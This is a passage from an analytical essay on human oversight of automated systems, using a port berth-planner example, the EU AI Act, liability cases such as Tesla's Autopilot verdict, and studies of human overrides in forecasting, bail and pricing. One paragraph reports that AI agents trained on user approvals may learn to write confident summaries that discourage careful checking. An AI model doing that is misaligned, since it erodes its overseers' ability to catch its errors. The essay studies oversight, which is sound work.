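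Bainbridge thought a deeper difficulty was that a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, and then asks a person to check those decisions. She called this "an impossible task". That is true of checking the computer's reasoning as it works, but the planner does not need to recalculate the berth plan to know that the fenders at Berth 2 are broken. The planner can catch errors caused by information missing from the software, but the port cannot rely on her to catch errors in the software's calculations.

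Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was unrealistic. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. A port is likely to spend less on this training, because it is hard to justify training people for something that happens four times a year.

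### The same pattern with AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that Bainbridge's irony recurs with AI agents. An agent works through many steps and asks its user to approve some of them. While trying to get a job done, the user also has to judge each step as an expert would, foresee its consequences and remember the wider plan. The agent produces plans and explanations faster than anyone can read them. After enough requests, people stop looking closely at what they approve, which is known as "approval fatigue". Mitchell and colleagues add that extended use weakens the skills people need to check the agent's work.

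In research on coding agents, experienced programmers took an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Training on users' approvals may also create a feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage careful reading. Similarly, port software that learns from accepted plans could come to treat every approval as proof of a good plan, even when the operator clicked "accept" within two seconds.

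Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, whereas a search engine returns a page for someone to evaluate. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt while agents are improving so quickly. Their direct evidence is still limited. Much of it consists of users' own accounts and early studies, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI help, a task very different from working in a control room. The older research on pilots and plant operators supports the argument better, though it concerns machines that did far fewer things.

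Several of their remedies would suit a port. The planner could write down her own choice of berth before seeing the software's. She could regularly make a plan without help, or the port could plant an occasional error in a recommendation to see whether she catches it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers may use the results to judge staff. A planner who fears being judged will concentrate on finding the planted errors.

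### Feeling responsible

Losing control can also change how people see their own part in an accident. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten short videos. In each video the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and the screen then listed six possible actions. Participants had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. One group could choose any of the six. For the other groups, an AI had greyed out some of the actions, leaving four, two or one. The AI never removed the right action in the first nine rounds, but in the tenth every action led to a crash. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they, the system and its developer had each been responsible for the crash.

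People left with only one available action, because other buttons were greyed out, felt less responsible than people in each of the groups with two, four or six. Those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. A Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the answers from lowest to highest and checks whether some groups rank higher than others, gave a statistic (H) of 98.87 for people's own responsibility. Dividing H by one less than the number of participants gives the share of the variation in ranks that the groups account for. Here that is 98.87 / 273, or about 36%, which is a large effect.

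Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between the groups, so the responsibility that people no longer felt did not pass to it. Ratings of the AI did differ between the groups with one and six actions, but the effect was much smaller, and the groups accounted for about 4% of the variation.

In the last round, no action could have saved the drone, so participants with six options had no more power to prevent the crash than participants with one. Those with six still felt more responsible, seemingly because they appeared to have a choice. A builder could therefore keep a planner feeling responsible by offering her three berths that are all unsuitable. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that they should not count as oversight.

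In the experiment, safety also conflicted with choice. In the first nine rounds, people whom the AI left with only one action made better decisions than everyone else, but cutting the options from six to four or two made no significant difference. This benefit depended on the AI never ruling out the right action, which no port can count on. The participants were also beginners in a short simulation where nothing was at stake. A professional planner who has to explain a damaged hull to her manager might feel responsible however few options she had.

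### What real control requires

Feeling responsible is a poor guide to having control, so a port needs another way to test for control. Sterz and colleagues (2024) list four things a person needs to oversee a system effectively: causal power over the system and its effects, knowledge of the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS version of the list replaces self-control with "agency", meaning that the person can override the system when appropriate.

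The planner has causal power if her override reaches the cranes and crews in time. If the software sends its orders at 3.15 a.m. unless she stops it, and she is dealing with a jammed gate until 3.20, she has no causal power that night. The override is of little use once the ship has berthed, even if the button works.

The operator knows that the berth's fenders are not sound, but she may not know that the software has assumed they are. She has to connect these two facts to catch the mistake, which is much easier if the screen lists the berth's condition among the reasons for choosing it.

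Self-control means that the planner can govern her own actions, which is difficult for someone who is exhausted or afraid. The EDPS describes job centres in Poland that used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories. Advisers could officially override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The port puts milder pressure of the same kind on the planner if she has to justify every override to her manager but never an acceptance.

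Whether an operator intends to oversee a system properly depends partly on her and partly on whoever sets her targets. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to review automated debt notices sent to people on welfare, but many processed them without proper review because management rewarded volume over accuracy. Similarly, a port that pays planners a bonus for each ship berthed on time gives them a reason not to ask about a berth's fenders.

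These are conditions for effective oversight, and not all of them are necessary for fair blame. Blaming the planner would be unfair if she could not stop the orders, could not have known about the danger or was too exhausted to think. But if she approved Berth 2 to protect her bonus, her bad intentions made her a poor overseer and do not excuse her. The port would share the responsibility because it offered the bonus.

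Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for meaningful human control that apply to the whole arrangement of people and machines. Crick (2026) summarises them in *Human rights in the loop*. "Tracking" means the system responds to the relevant human reasons. "Tracing" means its behaviour can be followed back to people who understand their role and can bear responsibility for the consequences.

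Broken fenders are a good reason to avoid Berth 2. The port's system fails the tracking condition if the software cannot take them into account. It meets the condition, at least for fenders, if the planner can mark the berth as closed and the software plans around it. It would also meet the condition if a sensor closed the berth automatically, without the planner's involvement. Tracking is therefore compatible with a lot of automation, as long as the machine's behaviour still follows the reasons that people at the port care about.

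Tracing fails if the planner approves plans she does not understand, her manager assumes that the builder has tested the software on damaged berths, and the builder assumes that the port checks its own fenders. Every plan then has a named approver, but nobody both understands the risk and accepts responsibility for it. The port could fix this by training the planner and giving her time to check. It could also assign responsibility to the engineering manager who decides which berths the software may use. That manager would be a better person to question after the accident than whoever was on shift. Tracing a decision back in this way is a useful defence against moral crumple zones because it can lead to someone who was not at the quay.

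### Oversight in name only

The EDPS warns that human oversight is often only symbolic. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it wants the organisation to presume that the decisions are automated and protect against errors accordingly. A port that followed this advice could not count the planner's approval as a safeguard merely because the procedure requires it. The EDPS also objects to using human review to justify a defective algorithm, because reviewers may miss subtle errors and relying on them gives the organisation less reason to test the software properly.

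The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly concluded, in a report of 14 September 2026, that the "mere presence" of a person in the process does not amount to meaningful involvement, and that reviewers need enough information and independence to reach their own view. Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available. Crick is right, because even a well-informed and independent planner is no safeguard if the orders have already gone out.

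Both bodies were mainly concerned with decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit. Their point about reviewers also applies to port decisions, such as where ships berth, because it depends on the reviewer's position, not on the subject of the decision.

In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights also objected that the UK laws that could cover AI apply mainly once a system is in use, which leaves responsibility with the users rather than the designers. The committee wants a new law requiring everyone who designs, develops or uses AI to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, as Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports. The government's deadline for responding has since passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry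 of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

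## Whom does the law hold responsible, the operator or the builder?

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts duties on both builders and users, like the law the UK committee wants. It mostly regulates "high-risk" systems and splits the duties between the "provider", which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses it professionally. At a port, the provider would be the builder and the deployer would be the port company. The Act's definition of "operator" includes providers, deployers, importers and distributors, so someone who quotes the Act on "operators" may be talking about the builder.

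### Duties on both sides

The human oversight rule reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires builders to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output, and stop the system safely.

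The builder can put such measures into the software, identify measures for the customer to carry out, or both. A builder might show the state of the fenders on the planner's screen, or it might only write "check the berth before accepting" in the manual and leave the check to the customer. The measures must suit the system's risks, but the article sets no minimum time for a person to step in.

The builder must also supply instructions. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires them to include the system's accuracy, what could reduce it, any known or foreseeable risks, and the maintenance and software updates the system needs. A port that wants to verify its software needs most of this information, though the article doesn't expressly require a record of failures at other customers.

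The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the customer, or deployer. A deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the builder and the authorities. It must also make sure that the data it controls is relevant and representative. If the Act covered berth planning, the data rule would make the port responsible for the missing fender record, because the port keeps the maintenance records.

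Deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Polish job centres where managers banned overrides would have struggled to meet this requirement. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly who this person is or how to enforce the requirement. The Act lets the deployer choose the person, but an inspector can still check whether the planner had any training and whether her manager let her reject a plan. The planner has no duties under these articles because she uses the system under the port company's authority.

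### When a customer becomes a builder

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A grid company that buys a tool to forecast demand and then connects it to the switches that cut off supply would probably become the provider. It would then have the duties listed in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, such as having a quality management system, technical documentation and a formal assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements.

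The original builder is no longer the provider of that system, but a 2026 amendment requires it to help by handing over documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. These duties don't apply if the builder clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. Cautious builders will presumably put that in every contract, which would leave the grid company with a provider's duties but little of the knowledge needed to carry them out.

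Overriding a recommendation does not make the port a provider, because moving one ship does not change the system. Retraining the software on a year of overrides might make the port a provider, because it could count as a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. It is unclear how much retraining would meet that definition. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted in June that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on the question.

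### From when, and for which systems

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices.

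Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company that buys a system in 2026 could therefore run it for years without these duties, and would have a reason to put off a redesign.

Berth planning will probably stay outside the high-risk rules. The infrastructure category covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but it does not list seaports. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* includes the example of a system that spots heavy objects on weak bridges and quaysides, but as part of road traffic. The 2026 amendment also stops tools used solely for efficiency or convenience from counting as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.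 Other port software could be high-risk. Annex III covers systems that allocate work based on people's behaviour or personal traits, which would include a tool that assigns shifts to crane drivers on that basis.

A system can still be classed as high-risk when a person makes the final decision. The Act exempts some listed systems that only perform a "preparatory task". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would deny this exemption to any system that produces a specific recommendation on a case, on the grounds that the recommendation plays a decisive role even if a person makes the decision. Yet the Commission's electricity examples treat a tool that warns of outages as low-risk partly because a controller decides what to do. The two tests are different, since the outage tool does not count as a safety component and so needs no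 exemption, but it is still odd that a human decision-maker matters much more in a control room than in a benefits office.

### Compensation and software updates

A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the fine does not go to anyone the system has hurt. Injured people will be able to claim compensation separately under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

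Under the old 1985 directive, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This made sense for a product like a ladder, which the manufacturer cannot change after selling it, but a software company can keep changing its product. The new directive therefore removes this defence where the defect comes from software or an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer counts as having control if it can supply updates, whether or not it does.

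A builder that can change the port's software overnight is therefore liable for defects it introduces that way, and can be liable for failing to send safety fixes. Billings's argument about pilots rests on the same moral premise, that people should answer for what they can affect, but here the premise applies to the builder. If the port substantially modifies the software outside the builder's control and puts it back into use, the port can count as the manufacturer instead.

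The directive has two limits that matter a lot at a port. Only natural persons can claim, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes, so the directive would cover a dockworker's broken leg but not a ship's dented hull.

It also helps claimants who cannot explain how a complicated system failed. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the manufacturer can produce evidence against it. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* slightly overstates the rule by saying that courts must presume a causal link whenever technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

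National law still applies to claims based on carelessness. The Commission proposed a directive to harmonise parts of that law for AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### When a score is the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a version of an argument builders sometimes make, that they only supply information and the customer decides. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, and it withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA maintained that it made no decisions, because the lender had refused the loan.

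EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse a loan. The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If only the lender counted as making a decision, a loan applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA calculated its scores.

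The ruling depends on how people actually use a system's output, so a lender's signature on the refusal did not protect SCHUFA. It only concerns decisions about people, so it gives no right to an explanation of which berth a ship is assigned. It could matter if a port used software to rank casual dockworkers for shifts and the foreman nearly always followed the ranking. SCHUFA ran its own scoring system and sold the results, whereas a builder whose software runs on the port's computers with the port's data is less able to explain a ranking. In that case, the port might be the decision-maker for both the ranking and the shifts.

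### Taking responsibility away from the user

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of a self-driving car generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, such as for speeding or running a red light. This person, called the "user-in-charge", is still responsible for other things, including insurance. Every authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or the software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the car drives. A car can qualify as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road.

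The car can ask the user to take over, and the user's immunity ends when the time allowed for this runs out. That time must be long enough for the user to prepare, and the car must also be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. These requirements are stricter than the autopilot standard that Elish criticised, which only requires a set handover time.

Compensation follows separate rules. Under a 2018 Act, when a self-driving car causes a crash, the insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Victims therefore do not have to wait for the user, the manufacturer and the software company to settle who was responsible.

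This approach is almost the reverse of section 91.3, which keeps the pilot responsible whatever the automation is doing. The difference is reasonable if the car needs no supervision, and the immunity depends on a regulator having confirmed that. No regulator does this for berth-planning software, so a port that promised its planners immunity would be protecting them from blame without any evidence that the software was safe to use unsupervised. The UK system is also unproven, since ministers said in 2025 that they planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

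For journeys with no user-in-charge, the Act requires a licensed operator, a company that must detect and deal with problems during the journey. This company may also be the self-driving entity. Waymo already works roughly like this in the United States, where it develops the driving software and runs a taxi service with it. The passenger in the back seat is not responsible for the driving, and Waymo cannot blame a customer for misusing its software. The law is adapting to this in California, where police have been able to send a notice to the manufacturer since July 2026 when a car with no driver breaks a traffic rule.

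When the same company builds and operates a system, it is easier to identify who is responsible. But the company has no outside customer, such as a port, that can refuse an update, demand test results or switch to another builder, so more depends on the regulator.

### A driver and Tesla

Cars that drive themselves much of the time but still need a driver's attention fall between these arrangements. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. Electrek reports that he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected both the stop sign and the parked car.

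McGee settled with the victims. Their case against Tesla went to a federal jury in Miami, which in August 2025 found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla's total was about $243 million.

Tesla said afterwards that McGee was solely at fault, partly because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. The jury held him mainly responsible but did not clear Tesla. The victims argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive or warn them of its limits. This argument concerned design choices Tesla had made years before the crash, not the speed Autopilot chose, so McGee's use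 of the accelerator does not refute it.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. The Chamber, a business lobby, has asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would create a duty to fit cars with features that are not industry standard. This objection is serious if the verdict means that a jury can invent design rules after a crash, but it is less convincing as a defence of an industry standard that might itself be too low.

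Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), which also supports Tesla in the appeal, concentrates on the $200 million in punitive damages. The foundation stresses that the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. But punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla itself behaved, and McGee's carelessness did not make Tesla's design choices any better or worse. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, is relevant because it addresses Tesla's own conduct.

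Even if the verdict survives, it will not fix the share of blame for other builders, because it was one jury's view of one crash under Florida law. How much a builder pays also depends on rules unrelated to its conduct. In Florida, a defendant in a case like this generally pays only its own percentage of the victims' losses. Under the EU's new directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink because a third party was also at fault. If that rule had applied to the same award, the victims could have claimed the full $129 million from Tesla, leaving Tesla to pursue McGee for his share.

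### Two nights at the port

Suppose the berth planner's port is in the EU and installed its software in 2027. On the first night, the software recommends Berth 2 and she accepts. The broken fenders give way, the hull needs $100,000 of repairs, and a dockworker is hurt.

The shipping line would normally claim against the port company, either under their contract or for negligence (failing to take reasonable care). Employers are generally liable for their staff's carelessness at work. If the planner knew about the fenders, she was probably careless to accept Berth 2, and the software's advice would be a poor excuse. If she did not know, the shipping line could blame whoever failed to record the damage. That person probably also works for the port company, so the company may well have to pay in either case.

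The dockworker might also have a claim against the builder, but only if the software was defective. It probably was if an update last month caused it to ignore berths marked as closed, but probably wasn't if it made a sensible plan from an incomplete maintenance record. If the software was defective, the builder would owe the dockworker full compensation, even if a more careful planner would have noticed the error. The builder could try to recover some of the money from the port.

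The port could in turn try to recover the cost of the hull from the builder, but a clause in their contract may defeat that claim if it makes "the operator" responsible for all final decisions or caps what the builder must pay. Such a clause cannot take away the dockworker's rights under the directive.

On the second night, the software recommends Berth 5, which is in good condition. The planner wrongly thinks the crane there is broken, so she rejects the recommendation and sends the ship to Berth 2, with the same results.

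The builder is now much less likely to be held liable. Nobody followed the software's recommendation, so the dockworker would find it hard to show that a defect in the software caused the injury, unless it displayed a false crane alarm or had raised so many false alarms about berths that planners had learned to ignore it. The port company is in much the same position as on the first night. The planner's decision was reasonable if the port's own status board listed the crane as broken and she had no reason to doubt the fenders, but careless if she dismissed a clear warning about Berth 2.

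An override therefore tends to move liability away from the builder, because it breaks the link between the recommendation and the harm. It does not automatically make the port liable, because the planner has to take reasonable care whether she accepts or rejects the advice. McGee's case shows that the builder may still be liable after an override if the complaint is about how it designed the system for its users.

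The override does change the evidence. The log from the second night contains a safer plan that the planner saw and turned down, which the shipping line's lawyers will find, whereas the log from the first night shows only that she did what the software suggested. A port that worries about lawsuits may conclude that accepting the software's plans is safer, even if its planners' overrides prevent more damage than they cause. The port's best protection is to have planners write down their reason at the time of each override. A note such as "Crane 5 listed as out of service at 3.05 a.m." is far more useful in court than a planner's memory two years later.

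This balance could change as the software improves. If a system has been right about berths for years, a court may start to expect a good reason for rejecting its advice, just as it might ask a doctor to explain departing from established guidelines. It would be fair to expect such deference only when the planner had no relevant information that the software lacked.

### Does negligence law expect too much?

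All of this assumes that a court can say what a reasonable planner would have done. Htin argues that it often can't, and that the law requires more vigilance than human overseers have. He cites a 2016 experiment in which people in a simulated fire followed a robot towards a blocked exit, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier and a safe route was clearly marked. He also cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which the pilots did not notice for several minutes that a fault in the automatic throttle was affecting the engines.

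His argument uses the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge. It treats someone as negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose the planner could radio the quay to ask about the fenders, at a cost of $5 in staff time. If one berthing in 2,000 would otherwise put a ship against unrecorded damage and cause a $100,000 loss, the expected loss is $100,000 / 2,000, or $50, so she should make the call. Recalculating the whole plan by hand would cost $200 of her time. If this would catch a calculation error that causes the same loss once in 10,000 plans, the expected loss is only $10, so skipping the check is not negligent.

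Even this overstates the second check's value, because it assumes she would catch every error. The value depends on how much the check reduces the probability of harm. If a tired planner would catch one such error in ten, the check is worth $1.

Htin's hardest case is a hospital AI that detects tumours from patterns no human can see. A doctor cannot verify its output, so B is effectively infinite. He thinks the formula then either breaks down or excuses the doctor. Excusing the doctor seems right, which suggests that the formula itself does not set too high a standard.

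The problem is more in how courts apply the law, since judges and juries already know the outcome. Htin argues that hindsight is a bigger problem with AI, because an engineer can find the sheared bolt after a bridge collapses, whereas even a neural network's developers may be unable to explain its error. When they can't, the court knows only the outcome and who was supposed to prevent it.

Htin also fears that a legal duty to oversee a system can turn ordinary human limits into automatic violations. Under the AI Act, this risk falls mainly on the organisation, which must provide trained and supported overseers. A planner's employer will usually pay for her mistakes as well. But she can still lose her job, and after a serious enough accident she could be prosecuted, as the Uber safety driver was.

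Htin would keep negligence law but make its requirements more specific. An organisation would be negligent if it gave someone an oversight role without designing the job around human abilities, including by training them for the system's failures. A developer would be presumed negligent after an unexplained accident unless it could show it had followed a recognised standard for managing AI risks. After the system's release, both would also have a duty to monitor it and report failures.

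The duty on organisations is the stronger proposal, because it makes a court examine the planner's working conditions before it considers what she clicked. The presumption against developers would help victims who cannot inspect the software, but its defence is too generous. A builder can complete every step of a risk-management standard and still sell port software whose errors nobody on a night shift could spot. A better rule would require the builder and the port to test whether planners catch errors under normal working conditions, and would let a court see the results.

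## Do operators' overrides improve decisions?

Whether overrides help on balance depends on how often they are right and how much is at stake when they are right or wrong. A planner at the port can use an override to keep a ship away from broken fenders, but can also send the ship towards them by wrongly thinking a crane is out of service. A court that saw how well the planners catch errors would therefore also need to know how often they change plans that were fine.

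Let q be the share of overrides that are right, g the average gain when one is right, and l the average loss when one is wrong, both compared with leaving the system's decision alone. The average effect of an override is then q × g − (1 − q) × l, which is positive when

q > l / (g + l)

If a right override saves the port $100 and a wrong one costs it $50, one in three overrides (50 / 150) must be right to break even. A planner can be wrong most of the time and still improve the port's results. If the gain is $50 and the loss $100, two in three must be right. If each override also takes $10 of the planner's time, the one-in-three threshold rises to 60 / 150, or 40%.

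This rule covers only the overrides people make, so a planner who makes two correct overrides a year passes easily, even if she accepts forty bad plans in the same year.

### Why the log misleads

A planner's overrides can shorten waits even if ships wait longer on the nights she makes them. Suppose the port checks its log and finds that ships waited two hours on average when the planner accepted the software's plan, and five hours when she overrode it. She mostly intervened on nights when a crane had broken down or the arrival data made no sense. If the software's plans would have led to eight-hour waits on those nights, her overrides saved an average of three hours.

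The error can also go the other way. A planner who changes plans only on quiet nights will have short waits after her overrides, even if each override made the outcome slightly worse. This is a selection problem, because operators choose which cases to override, and those cases differ from the rest before anyone intervenes. A fair comparison sets what happened after an override against what would have happened in the same case without it, but the log records only what happened. The log may also include the software's estimate for the plan the planner rejected, but that estimate doesn't account for the broken fenders that made her reject it.

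Sometimes a decision makes it impossible to observe the outcome needed to evaluate it. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial never learns whether that person would have turned up in court.

### Adjusting forecasts

Sales forecasts largely avoid this problem, because a company can keep both the software's forecast and the planner's and compare them with what it sold. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) makes this comparison for more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the companies, the planners' changes made forecasts more accurate on average. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Planners were much less likely to improve a forecast by raising it than by lowering it.

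An earlier article by two of the researchers, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), describes the same companies in more detail. Planners at the food manufacturer changed 91% of the forecasts their expensive software produced. Across the three companies where changes helped, they reduced the average error by only 3.6 percentage points. The error would have fallen by more than 20 points if the companies had banned upward changes and kept the downward ones. More than a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction, because sales came in below the software's original forecast.

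Fildes and Goodwin think large changes did better because making them takes some courage. A planner who doubles a forecast will have to explain herself if it goes wrong, so she probably has a good reason, such as a promotion missing from the software's data. Many small changes seemed intended more to show that the planner was still doing her job. But a company could not simply reject all small changes, because planners who wanted their changes to count would start making bigger ones.

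At the fourth company, a retailer, planners' upward changes increased the average error from 32% to 65%. The planners were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out, which is higher than the most likely level of sales. If the software forecast sales of 500, a planner might enter 550 to be safe. The study counted these overrides as errors, although they served a purpose that its measure did not account for. The planners were still at fault for calling both numbers "forecasts", and they had never checked whether the extra stock was worth its cost.

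Later work has been less encouraging. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Large downward changes still tended to help. But they found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and planners often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. This casts some doubt on the idea that large changes reflect good private information, although some may.

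Much of this research concerns fairly simple statistical software, but Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, studied machine-learning forecasts in a retail field experiment. They found that people added most to long-range forecasts when uncertainty was low and least to short-range forecasts when uncertainty was high. If demand for a product swings at random, a planner has nothing to add to the forecast, even though she may feel that such an erratic product needs her judgement.

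### Bail judges

In American courts, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 of these decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk, using factors such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants recommended for detention and detained 12% of those recommended for release.

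The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial. This makes a good override unusually easy to define, but the outcome can be observed only for defendants whom a judge released. The court's shift system assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, which let the researchers see how such defendants behave when free and estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone.

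They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Otherwise, a judge who locked up more people would seem better at spotting risk simply because fewer defendants had the chance to reoffend.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. The other 10%, about six judges, did better.

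These six or so judges had no more experience than their colleagues, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants with similar records. The main difference seems to have been how they used information that the algorithm left out of its score. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the better judges gave more importance to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the worse ones gave more importance to demographic factors such as race.

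The worse judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. The extra detentions had no detectable effect on misconduct.

All the judges received the same kind of report on each defendant, and they generally made up their minds before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Private information therefore helps only if the person knows which parts of it matter. The court also could not easily limit overrides to the best judges. The researchers could estimate how many judges beat the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show reliably which ones did.

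### Prices and car parts

A company can avoid the selection problem more directly by blocking overrides at random. Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, uses an algorithm to set its discounts. Managers who specialise in one category, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can then cut prices further. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on these price cuts. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

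The first experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. To limit the risk to the business, the team included only the half of the managers' price cuts with the lowest predicted profit margins. The team blocked these cuts for a random selection of products and allowed them for the rest. The managers did not know about the experiment. Blocking the cuts raised prices by 30% and reduced sales by 65%, but increased profit by 237%. That percentage is probably so large because the initial profit was small, since some of the discounted products were losing money overall.

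The first experiment tested only overrides that already looked bad, so it does not show that managers should leave prices alone. The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every price cut in the treatment group, whatever its expected quality. Among products for which managers had proposed cuts, prices rose by 14% and revenue fell by 38%, with no statistically significant change in profit. Blocking the better half of the cuts reduced profit. Blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, but that result could have been due to chance.

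The researchers had sorted good overrides from bad ones in advance using the company's own predictions, which could not include what only the managers knew. One reason this worked may be that managers set the same discount in every country, even where demand differed, and the algorithm's predictions could reveal this mistake. Another may be that Zalando lets managers change a price by more in one week than it lets the algorithm. Huelden and colleagues suggest that some good overrides went beyond the algorithm's limits in cases where its own predictions supported a bigger discount.

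Two weeks is a short time to judge a discount, though. A manager may cut the price of winter coats to avoid a large unsold stock in April, and a two-week trial would miss most of that benefit.

Managers at car-parts retailers have a mixed record too. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) describes a trial in which managers' overrides reduced profit overall. The managers did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining ones. The software has years of sales data on an old part but little on a new one.

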